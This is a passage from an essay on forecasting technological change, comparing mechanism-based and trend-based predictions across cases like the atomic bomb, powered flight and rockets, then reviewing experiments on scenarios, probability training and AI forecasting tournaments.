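*The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern value for the critical mass as about 46 kilograms, so Frisch and Peierls's estimate was about 77 times too small. Reed attributes the error to the cross-section, which nobody had yet measured for fast neutrons. The mass depends on the cube of the radius, so overestimating the cross-section by a factor of a little over four would explain the whole error.

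The conclusion was still right, because the question was whether a bomb would need tons or kilograms, and an error by a factor of 77 left the answer in kilograms. An earlier published estimate, for a different arrangement, had been 44 tons, which no airplane could carry. Frisch and Peierls were less lucky with their plan for obtaining the uranium-235. They thought only thermal diffusion could produce enough, but the Americans tried that method late, and it couldn't enrich uranium all the way to weapons grade.

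The British committee that followed up the memorandum reported in July 1941. Ord compared its estimates with what actually happened:

| Quantity | 1941 estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 per bomb | 10 kg | 5 or 6 times as much |
| Explosive power | 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons |
| Cost of the plant | $20 million | More than 40 times as much |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About 70 times as much |

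The forecast was off by a factor of about five on the physics and too low by a factor of 40 to 70 on the costs. Niels Bohr, by contrast, overestimated the cost. He had doubted that anyone could build a bomb without turning the whole United States into a factory, but the Manhattan Project used about 0.4% of national output at its peak.

The same kind of reasoning also produced confident forecasts that failed. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion, the reaction in a hydrogen bomb, within two decades. The United States spent fifteen years and about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered airplane before cancelling it in 1961. The nuclear physics was sound in both cases. Hot gas held fusion back by escaping from its magnetic container in ways nobody had predicted, and the airplane needed heavy shielding to protect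 its crew.

### Powered flight

In 1901 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a machine able to carry a man through the air at will would need some new metal or new force. If you double an airplane's length, width and height, its wings have four times the area but it weighs eight times as much. Newcomb reasoned that birds can fly because they are small. The geometry is correct, but it shows only that flight gets harder with size. Whether one person is too heavy also depends on how much a wing lifts.

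That was what Wilbur and Orville Wright measured. Engineers calculated lift with a formula of the form

L = k S V² C,

where S is the area of the wing, V the airspeed, C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant that dated from the eighteenth century. The accepted value of k was 0.005. After disappointing results with their gliders, the Wrights concluded that it should be about 0.0033, and in late 1901 they tested model wings in a wind tunnel to find good values of C. Their 1903 airplane had 510 square feet of wing and flew at about 30 miles per hour. With C at 0.5, the corrected formula gives a lift of 757 pounds, and the airplane weighed about 750 with its pilot. The old constant would have given 1,148 pounds, enough to make a much heavier machine look practical.

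The Wright brothers also calculated that they needed an engine of about eight horsepower, and built one that produced twelve. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, counts their work as a big discontinuity and explains it by saying they were "more analytical and capable than any before them". But even they had little idea when people would fly. Wilbur later recalled telling his brother in 1901, two years before they succeeded, that men would not fly for fifty years.

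Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, also had an engineering plan and much more money than the Wrights. He had flown an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile in 1896, and he scaled up the design to carry a pilot. The piloted version crashed into the Potomac twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights' first flight. An observer who trusted detailed plans could easily have backed Langley.

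In AI Impacts' data, the jump in Atlantic crossing speed comes in 1919, sixteen years after the Wrights' first flight. Their first airplane was roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of the decade, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Airplanes improved year by year without affecting the Atlantic record until one could fly the distance. It crossed at 106 knots, while the liners' record was 26 knots and had been rising by about 0.22 knots a year, so the jump equaled about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace describes it as a threshold effect, in which one quantity (range) has to reach a certain level before progress in another (speed) shows up in the record. A graph of airplane ranges could have helped predict the jump, unlike a graph of liner speeds.

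The crossing barely succeeded. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, finds that the first version of a new technology usually has very little practical value, and that improvement afterwards is fast. The 1858 cable also fits this pattern. Korzekwa's clearest exception is the nuclear bomb, which was devastating on first use. Its materials were so scarce and expensive that the engineers had a strong reason to skip the usual crude prototype.

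### Missiles and satellites

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the basic calculation for spaceflight in 1903. A rocket speeds up by throwing its fuel out backwards, and it gets lighter as it does so. If the exhaust leaves at speed u, the rocket's total gain in speed is

v = u ln(m₀/m₁),

where m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Staying in a low orbit requires about 7.9 kilometers per second. With an exhaust speed of 3, typical of the engines of the 1950s, the fuelled rocket has to weigh about 14 times as much as the empty one, even before allowing for air resistance and the pull of gravity on the way up. That is very hard to build. If the rocket drops its empty first stage halfway, however, each stage needs a ratio of only about 3.7.

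The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovsky foresaw spaceflight. He was right about the principle and liquid fuel, but wrong about the timing. In a radio address near the end of his life, he said he had once expected a trip to Mars to be many centuries away, but now thought many of his listeners would see the first journey beyond the atmosphere.

Other people also did the arithmetic and reached the wrong conclusion. In 1926 the scientist A. W. Bickerton pointed out that a gram of nitroglycerine contains only about a tenth of the energy that a gram needs to escape the Earth, and concluded that shooting at the Moon was basically impossible. His figures were fine, but a rocket doesn't have to carry all its fuel to the Moon, because it burns most of it near the ground. Wernher von Braun was too optimistic. In a book published in 1952, he worked out in detail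 how ten ships could take seventy people to Mars using ordinary rocket fuels. His calculation showed roughly what such a trip would require, but no government wanted to pay for it.

The intercontinental missile is the case where a trend might have helped most. The Soviet R-7, which also launched the first satellite, flew successfully in August 1957. It was about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Yet Grace argues that someone watching the trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range determines its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the most efficient angle covers ground at

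√(gR/2),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R the range. For a crossing of 1,600 miles this is about 6,900 knots, more than twenty times as fast as the record-holding airplane in AI Impacts' data. The first missile able to cross the ocean therefore had to produce an enormous jump, unless airplanes somehow became that fast first. The physics gives the size of the jump. For the date, you would extend the trend in rocket range and see when it reached 1,600 miles.

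This is a good example of how the two methods can work together, but Grace worked it out decades later. She doesn't name anyone who made the forecast this way before 1957.

### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only when it is very cold. The first known one, mercury, was discovered in 1911 and worked below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1973 the record was 23.2 kelvin, a gain of about 0.3 kelvin a year. In 1986 researchers at IBM in Zurich found a ceramic that worked at about 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a related one worked at 93 kelvin.

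BCS theory, the established explanation of superconductivity, dates from 1957. According to Grace, physicists understood it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. Extrapolating the temperature record was more accurate here than trusting the theory, since the trend line from 1973 would have passed 30 kelvin in about 1995, nine years late. But the same line does not reach 93 kelvin until about 2202. AI Impacts calculates that the second ceramic alone was a 140-year jump from the first.

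Causal reasoning about the physics helped the Zurich researchers, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, decide to try such materials, but it did not give them the temperature at which the materials would superconduct. In 1964 the physicist William Little had used a proposed mechanism to make a much bolder prediction, that a suitably designed organic molecule might superconduct above room temperature. The first organic superconductor, made in 1980, worked only at about one kelvin.

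### When knowing the mechanism helped

These are the main forecasts, leaving out for the moment the plans that came to nothing:

| Forecast | Basis | Years before the event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives trend to 1942 | Curve | 3 | Thousands of years late |
| Wells on atomic bombs, 1914 | Narrative | 31 | Right weapon, wrong mechanism, war 11 years late |
| Rutherford on atomic power, 1933 | Mechanism | 12 | Wrong |
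| Szilard on the chain reaction, 1934 | Mechanism | 11 | Right, but no date |
| Frisch and Peierls on the bomb, 1940 | Mechanism with numbers | 5 | Right, but critical mass 77 times too small |
| Newcomb on flight, 1901 | Mechanism | 2 | Wrong |
| The Wrights' design calculations | Mechanism with numbers | Up to 2 | Right |
| Liner speeds to 1909 | Curve | 10 | About 350 years late |
| Tsiolkovsky on spaceflight, 1903 | Mechanism with numbers | 54 | Right, but expected it much later |
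| Bickerton on reaching the Moon, 1926 | Mechanism with numbers | 33 | Wrong |
| Superconductor records to 1973 | Curve | 14 | About 215 years late |
| Usual reading of BCS theory, 1957 | Mechanism | 30 | Wrong, by a factor of three |

The curves missed all three jumps by centuries. This is partly true by definition, since AI Impacts calls something a jump only if it is far off the curve. But the comparison does show that the old record contained no warning. The curves that could have helped, as with missiles, were those for the new technology.

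Forecasts based on mechanisms were right four times and wrong four times. In each success, people already understood the relevant physics or had just learned the missing fact, and one or two quantities determined whether the technology could work, such as the critical mass, the lift of a wing, or the speed of a rocket's exhaust. This supports forecasting from mechanisms where such a quantity exists. But Newcomb and Bickerton also relied on well-understood physics, and they went wrong because they compared the wrong quantities or never measured the one that mattered.

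A forecast is also more reliable if its conclusion can survive a large error. Frisch and Peierls could be wrong by a factor of 77 and still be right that a bomb was practical, because the alternative was a bomb of many tons. The Wrights needed more accuracy. An error of 50% in a single constant had spoiled their early designs, so they had to build a wind tunnel. Fusion power also depends on a few quantities that physicists can identify, such as the temperature of the gas and how long it stays hot. But they couldn't reliably calculate how long it would stay hot, and small losses of heat were enough to ruin the result.

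None of the people who correctly foresaw how a technology would work gave a good date for it well in advance. Szilard gave no date, Tsiolkovsky expected centuries, and Wilbur Wright guessed fifty years for flight, which took two. Wells came closest to a date for the bomb, in a work of fiction. The dates depended on money, war and persistence, which the physics doesn't cover.

There are good reasons to distrust this evidence, which comes from a handful of famous cases. We remember Szilard because he was right, and MIRI commissioned its study of him because people had cited him as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology. Adding the five failed plans (fusion power, the nuclear airplane, Langley's machine, von Braun's Mars fleet and Little's superconductor) would lower the success rate of mechanisms from four in eight to four in thirteen, and five more failures would be easy to find.

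Knowing the answer also makes it much easier to see which argument was sound. In 1933, Rutherford was the most distinguished nuclear physicist in the world, and Szilard was an unemployed refugee who couldn't name an element that would sustain a chain reaction. An outsider would have had good reason to side with Rutherford. Korzekwa found that experts often disagreed substantially about which methods would work until shortly before an advance. A fairer test would use forecasts that weren't chosen for being famous. For example, one could take every patent filed in 1934 for a new source of energy and count how many ever worked.

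## Experiments on how scenarios affect judgement

Experiments avoid the bias of studying famous cases, because the researcher decides in advance who will use which method and counts everyone's answers. Most experiments on scenarios have measured how a story changes people's beliefs, and only a few have checked whether the new beliefs were more accurate.

### A cause makes an event seem likelier

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*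 (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports average answers (geometric means) of 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

These answers can't both be right. Relations break down in every possible future that contains both events, and also in some futures without an invasion, so

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination to be more likely than one of its parts. The forecasters also made this mistake about oil when they gave a 30% fall in American consumption a 0.22% chance, but gave the same fall together with a dramatic price rise a 0.36% chance.

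Extra detail has to fit the rest of a scenario to make it seem more probable. In the best-known problem, students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice at university. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description of Linda, almost everyone got it right. In another problem, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the equivalent mistake when the problem asked about one man having had a heart attack and a different man being over 55, which removed the causal link.

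Tversky and Kahneman used a bet to test whether the students had just understood "probable" in some looser sense. The bet involved a die with four green faces and two red. Students could bet on the sequence red-green-red-red-red or on the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can never appear without the shorter one, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die. Of the students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, as did 62% of those who didn't.

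The Istanbul result can be read more charitably, since no forecaster saw both versions of a question and so none contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't thought of, which may have improved their estimates. Tversky and Kahneman found something similar with crimes. Some students read that a suspect might have killed an employee, and 23% of them ranked this above the possibility that he was a drug addict. With the words "to prevent him from talking to the police" added, 50% did. The effect tended to appear when the motive was plausible but not obvious. Still, a failure of imagination can't explain the heart attack problem, where students saw both statements. A scenario can inform people about a neglected route and also persuade them more than it should, and the Istanbul answers don't show how much each effect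 contributed.

Longer stories have a bigger problem. If a scenario has ten independent steps, and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

Every step looks like a safe bet, but the whole story will probably not happen. Real steps are rarely independent, though. Suppose there is an even chance that conditions are favorable, so that each step has a 95% chance, or unfavorable, so that each has a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises to

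(0.95¹⁰ + 0.65¹⁰) / 2 ≈ 0.31.

If the steps all stood or fell together, it would be 80%.

The ending might also come about in other ways, so none of these numbers is its probability. *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI overtaking human researchers, is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but that is little evidence about whether AI will overtake them.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were good for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main way of estimating probabilities. One of their reasons was that people can easily picture the one way a plan succeeds, but it can fail in many ways. In the independent case above, the plan has an 89% chance of failing, although no single step has more than a 20% chance of going wrong. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky drew a similar lesson from the Istanbul experiment and warned about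 futurists who spin "unconscionably plausible" histories of the future.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

People can become more confident in an outcome just by picturing it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. The first group then thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did. Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in 1991 and concluded that people grow more confident in a possibility after any task that makes them temporarily treat it as true. Having them explain a different outcome can reduce the effect.

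That suggests writing several scenarios instead of one. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring political experts' predictions, tried this with experts who considered the possible breakup of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the results in Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the various outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when only one outcome can happen. After they worked through detailed scenarios about Canada, their probabilities added up to 158% on average.

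For example, an expert might start by giving Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. The expert then considers four ways it could break up, finds each believable and gives each 15%. That makes 60% for a breakup, so unless the expert lowers the 80%, the total is 140%. Dividing every answer by the total would make them add up to 100% but wouldn't make them accurate, because being easy to picture may have raised some probabilities far more than others.

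The exercise also made the experts less accurate, since it raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen. Accuracy suffered most among the "foxes" who specialized in the topic. Foxes, in Tetlock's terms, draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big theory. This time the hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the strange possibilities.

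Canada stayed together, so people who dismissed a breakup were bound to do well on that topic. If it had broken up, an exercise that made people take that possibility more seriously might have looked very good. The sum of 158% is a mistake whatever happened, so it is much stronger evidence against the exercise than the loss of accuracy.

### Scenarios as a cure for overconfidence

Shell took up scenario planning in the late 1960s, and its successful response to the oil price rise of 1973 made the method famous. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using it. Planners want scenarios to stop managers from relying on a single expected future, and usually don't treat them as forecasts. Consultants sell the method partly as a cure for overconfidence.

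Paul Schoemaker, in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), suggested that scenarios might work by using one bias to counter another. A good story makes a strange future seem more likely than it should, which may help someone who is too sure of the future they already expect. In his experiments, MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, with a range around each, and they gave wider ranges after using scenarios.

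That experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they had thought about the question twice. In a 1996 experiment by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek that did have one, psychology undergraduates became more confident, not less, after reading one or more scenarios. Their forecasts reached five decades ahead, on topics such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. The MBA students knew their topics better, which might also explain why the results differed. In a third experiment, from 2013, students who used scenarios were less swayed by how a problem was worded and rated their own decisions more highly, though such ratings can easily be wrong.

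Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, could find only these three experiments, all of which used students. The researchers therefore ran workshops for American transport agencies, with experts who knew that the agency would use their advice. Before a workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make certain investments, such as highways and rail lines, over the next thirty years, and how sure they were. The experts then studied one of several scenarios in a group, answered again, heard from the groups that had studied the other scenarios, and answered a third time.

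Scenarios changed experts' judgments at both an ocean port and a state transport department, but hardly affected their average confidence. At the port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgments between the first and last rounds, while their average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%.

The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. After studying a single scenario, the port's experts changed 62 of their judgments about investments that their group had found useful in it, and 63% of those changes favored the investment. They also changed 70 judgments about investments that their group had found wasteful, and 69% of those changes went against the investment. This isn't very surprising, since the experts had just voted on which investments were useful, but it means that whoever chooses the scenario has some influence over the advice. People who had started out certain changed only 37% of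 their judgments, compared with 71% for everyone.

In a third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency became more willing to keep their options open after hearing about several scenarios. The share of recommendations for the least flexible kind of plan fell from 65% to 50%. This shift is sensible if the future is hard to predict. But the workshops had no control groups either, and nobody yet knows which investments will turn out to be right.

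Role-play has a better record on accuracy. Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts, such as an artists' union's occupation of a gallery to demand government money, and asked them to choose from a list what the parties had eventually decided. Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. People told to think carefully about each side's point of view did barely better, but when people played the parties and argued with each other, they reached the real decision about 60% of the time.

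Having people act out a conflict produced information that thinking about it did not, presumably because nobody can easily imagine all the moves and countermoves alone. This supports using role-play to forecast how the parties in a conflict will react. It might help predict how a government would respond to a new weapon, but not whether the weapon will work.

### Scenario training against probability training

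The closest thing to a direct test of the two styles took place in a forecasting tournament. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, had five university groups compete to predict world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that one of these groups, the Good Judgment Project, ran on its own volunteers.

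They randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups. Three groups had no training, three had scenario training and three had probability training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Within each set of three groups, people in one group worked alone, people in another worked alone but could see what others had predicted, and people in the third worked in teams of up to 25.

The scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Collins adds in *Better forecasting* that trainees learned to look for the forces driving events and to consider best and worst cases. The probability training taught people to look for reference classes, average estimates from models, polls and experts, and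 extend trends. It warned them about overconfidence, ignoring base rates and favoring evidence that supports what they already think.

Over the first year, 85 questions closed. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more.

How much more? The published comparisons come as t-statistics, which mix the size of a difference with the number of people. For two groups of about equal size, the difference in standard deviations is roughly

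d = 2t / √df,

where df is the number of people minus two. Scenario training beat no training with t = 3.25 and df = 1,056, so d is about 0.20. Probability training beat scenario training with t = 2.23 and df = 1,053, so d is about 0.14. These are small effects. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with probability training would beat a random person with scenario training about 54% of the time. (A gap this large would arise by luck less than 3% of the time if the two kinds of training were equally good.) Teamwork mattered more. By the same calculation, people in teams were about 0.7 standard deviations more accurate than people working entirely alone.

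Mellers and colleagues also give average Brier scores at different stages of a question's life. Their version of the score adds up the errors on every outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2, and always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question would score 0.5. Averaging across the three ways of working gives:

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
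| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training seems to have reduced the error by about 9% in the first week and made almost no difference after that. Probability training reduced it by 11% to 14% throughout. Scenario training may have helped early because thinking of more possibilities is most useful when little news has arrived. However, these are raw averages and people chose which questions to answer, so the pattern is only suggestive.

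Scenarios helped the volunteers in this study, but they had made the experts' judgements worse in Tetlock's earlier one. Tetlock worked on both studies. The most obvious difference is that the volunteers had learned to avoid the experts' mistakes, including giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. They also didn't have to write a detailed story about every question. The training results therefore support imagining more possibilities while following some rules about probability, but they are little evidence of what happens without those rules.

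Probability training's advantage over scenario training may also depend on the questions asked. The statistical test treats the many forecasters as the sample, but they all drew on the same 85 questions. A different year's news might have favored scenario training. The second year didn't settle this because the researchers dropped scenario training. Probability training again beat no training, on 114 new questions.

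Nobody in the experiment fitted a growth model. Probability training is closer to growth modelling than scenario training is, because it teaches people to extend trends, but it also covers reference classes, averaging and several warnings. Any of these might have produced the improvement.

### When multiplying the steps goes wrong

Someone who knows about the conjunction fallacy may multiply the probabilities of all the steps in a story. This can produce the opposite mistake, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

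Yudkowsky's main example was Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave each of them a 50% chance. Since 0.5⁶ is about 0.016, Silver put the chance of success at 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote about it the next year, Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's numbers he should have had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

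Part of the trouble is that we should estimate each probability as if all the earlier steps had happened. A candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than you thought. Suppose we keep Silver's 50% for the first stage but raise the next three to 60%, 70% and 80%. Suppose we also use 90% and 80% for the last two, which is roughly how Yudkowsky read the markets. The product is then 12% instead of 2%. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this rule don't raise their estimates enough, because imagining a surprise is much less convincing than seeing one.

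People also avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a 98% chance given the earlier ones, all ten have an 82% chance of happening. Someone who says 80% for each step will arrive at 11%. Each 80% estimate sounds reasonable, and a skeptic can make almost any outcome look very unlikely by adding more steps. The multiplication also leaves out any other ways of reaching the outcome.

Yudkowsky's harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman objected that his estimate for each step already assumed the earlier steps had gone well, and that there was only one likely route to success. He wanted to see more examples of people breaking questions into steps before anybody called it a fallacy. One reader replied that it would be daunting to adjust about thirty estimates properly for everything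 that had gone right before them. Another, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, said its top forecasters broke questions into steps "all the time".

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further than Yudkowsky's Trump example and argues that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives systematically low answers, including about an AI takeover. Kaufman's request for more examples seems fair, because Trump's nomination is a single case, and Yudkowsky picked it because the forecast was failing. Showing that the method is biased in general would require collecting many forecasts made this way, including the dull ones, and comparing them with how often the events happened.

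The two fallacies are compatible. People may find a ten-step story too convincing when they read it, yet find its ending too unlikely when they multiply the probabilities of the steps. It would help to also estimate the probability of the ending directly, without looking at the steps, and to work out why the two estimates differ.

### Trust in numbers

Equations can impress people for bad reasons too. In 2012 Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician, showed summaries of two research papers to 200 people with postgraduate degrees. One summary had an extra sentence with an equation that came from an unrelated paper and made no sense there. People tended to rate the research more highly when its summary included the equation, except for those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

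Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster found in 1995 that people often preferred a narrow range that just missed the true figure to a much wider one that contained it. Readers may be drawn to the precise figures from growth models like Roodman's and the 1960 population forecast for the same reason, and may not notice that those figures hold only if the equation is right.

People sometimes trust formulas too little. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it forecast better than a human. Most of this research is about people who receive a formula's answer, so we learn little from it about the person who chose the formula, who may have tried several and kept the one that gave a sensible result.

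### Short questions and rare surprises

The training experiment's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418. Over a few months, "nothing much will change" is usually a good forecast, and probability training teaches people to start from how often things have changed before. This may be less useful over thirty years, because the conditions that produced those frequencies can disappear. The transport workshops looked thirty years ahead, but nobody can score them yet.

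One event in the tournament surprised everybody. A question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, as bad as if they had said 15% throughout. Untrained people working alone scored 1.31, equivalent to 19%. The teams weren't necessarily wrong to lower their estimates, since most events with a 15% chance don't happen. But a method that usually does well by expecting little change will tend to do badly when something does change, and this will hardly affect its overall score in a tournament with few surprises.

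Large jumps in technology are much rarer than deaths at sea. AI Impacts puts their rate at 0.1% a year for each technology. At that rate, if all 85 of the first year's questions had been about separate technologies and had stayed open for a full year, the researchers would have had to repeat the experiment for about twelve years to expect one jump.

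## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress

AI has advanced so quickly that a tournament lasting only a few years can include large changes, unlike most of the Good Judgment Project's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, who were generalists with very accurate records in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons, and they earned rewards for accuracy and good arguments. The tournament ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

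### Accuracy in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by the summer of 2025. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

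However, individual participants failed to beat two very simple formulas. One predicted no change, and the other, a crude growth model, extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change must have been badly wrong about AI, but there were so few AI questions that this had little effect on its overall score.

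On AI, both groups expected too little. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

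The experts' 8.6% for Olympiad gold is close to Christiano's 8% and about half of Yudkowsky's 16%.

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios and get odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four depended on the same language models improving, and anyone who underestimated those models would probably have missed all four. If we count them as a single event, the odds are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The right figure is somewhere between these two estimates.

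In green technology, the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. Trusting whichever group expected more progress would therefore have worked for AI but not for carbon capture.

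### Reasons for the low forecasts

Unlike the volunteers trained in scenarios or probability, the participants were not told which method to use, so their written reasons are the best evidence of how they forecast. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, collected the teams' arguments about when advanced AI would arrive. These arguments concern the coming decades more than the next benchmark score, but the same beliefs probably influenced forecasts of both.

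One team, quoted by Hadshar, described its main disagreement as "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Some had seen the impressive models of the previous year or two and expected rapid growth, while others pointed out that people had been making overoptimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. The latter argument takes an outside view, but its reference class is past predictions about AI rather than AI's actual progress. Other participants used a more recent reference class and noted that machine learning had lately reached milestones sooner than expected.

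Causal arguments also led people to expect slow progress. Several teams thought advanced AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, not just larger models. One warned that a curve that will eventually flatten looks exponential until it does, so you can't extend it to predict when it will flatten.

These arguments failed most clearly on the question about spending. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, 2023) reports that both groups expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost only $100–180 million. Within about a year, companies were spending more on a single run than the tournament had forecast for 2024. Participants with low forecasts had argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million and that spending could not keep growing so fast. One team calculated that an earlier trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies'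 entire budgets. This is a good reason to expect the trend to end eventually, but not at $100 million. Discussion made the forecasts worse, because the experts started with much higher ones and lowered them.

Some of the errors had less to do with method than with not knowing the latest results. In 2021 the forecasting platform Hypermind asked superforecasters to predict the best score on MATH in June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the result was 50%. Nearly all of the improvement came from one paper, on Google's Minerva model, published the day before the deadline. In the first stage of the XPT, superforecasters still gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% by 2024. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva, and suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about it in time.

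Steinhardt, who had commissioned the 2021 forecasts, combined the two styles in a July 2022 forecast of the MATH score. Steinhardt looked at overall trends and listed possible improvements with the number of points each might add. For example, training on more mathematical data might add five points, and better ways of making a model write out its steps might add three to five. The score a year later was 69.6%, near the middle of the predicted range. Steinhardt then reviewed the reasons for the forecast and found that most of the expected improvements had happened, but that the list had left out the gain from training larger models on more data of every kind.

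The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better, so working through the causes gave no obvious advantage in accuracy, but it let Steinhardt check whether an accurate forecast had been lucky.

### A survey of AI enthusiasts

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast developments up to the end of 2025. It recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter. They were much more excited about AI than the XPT's superforecasters, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results:

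| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

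The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking. Respondents who explained their forecasts often pointed to how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend, or expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on such a test.

The FrontierMath forecast was excellent partly because of luck. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards, so the overall median was accurate partly because these errors offset each other.

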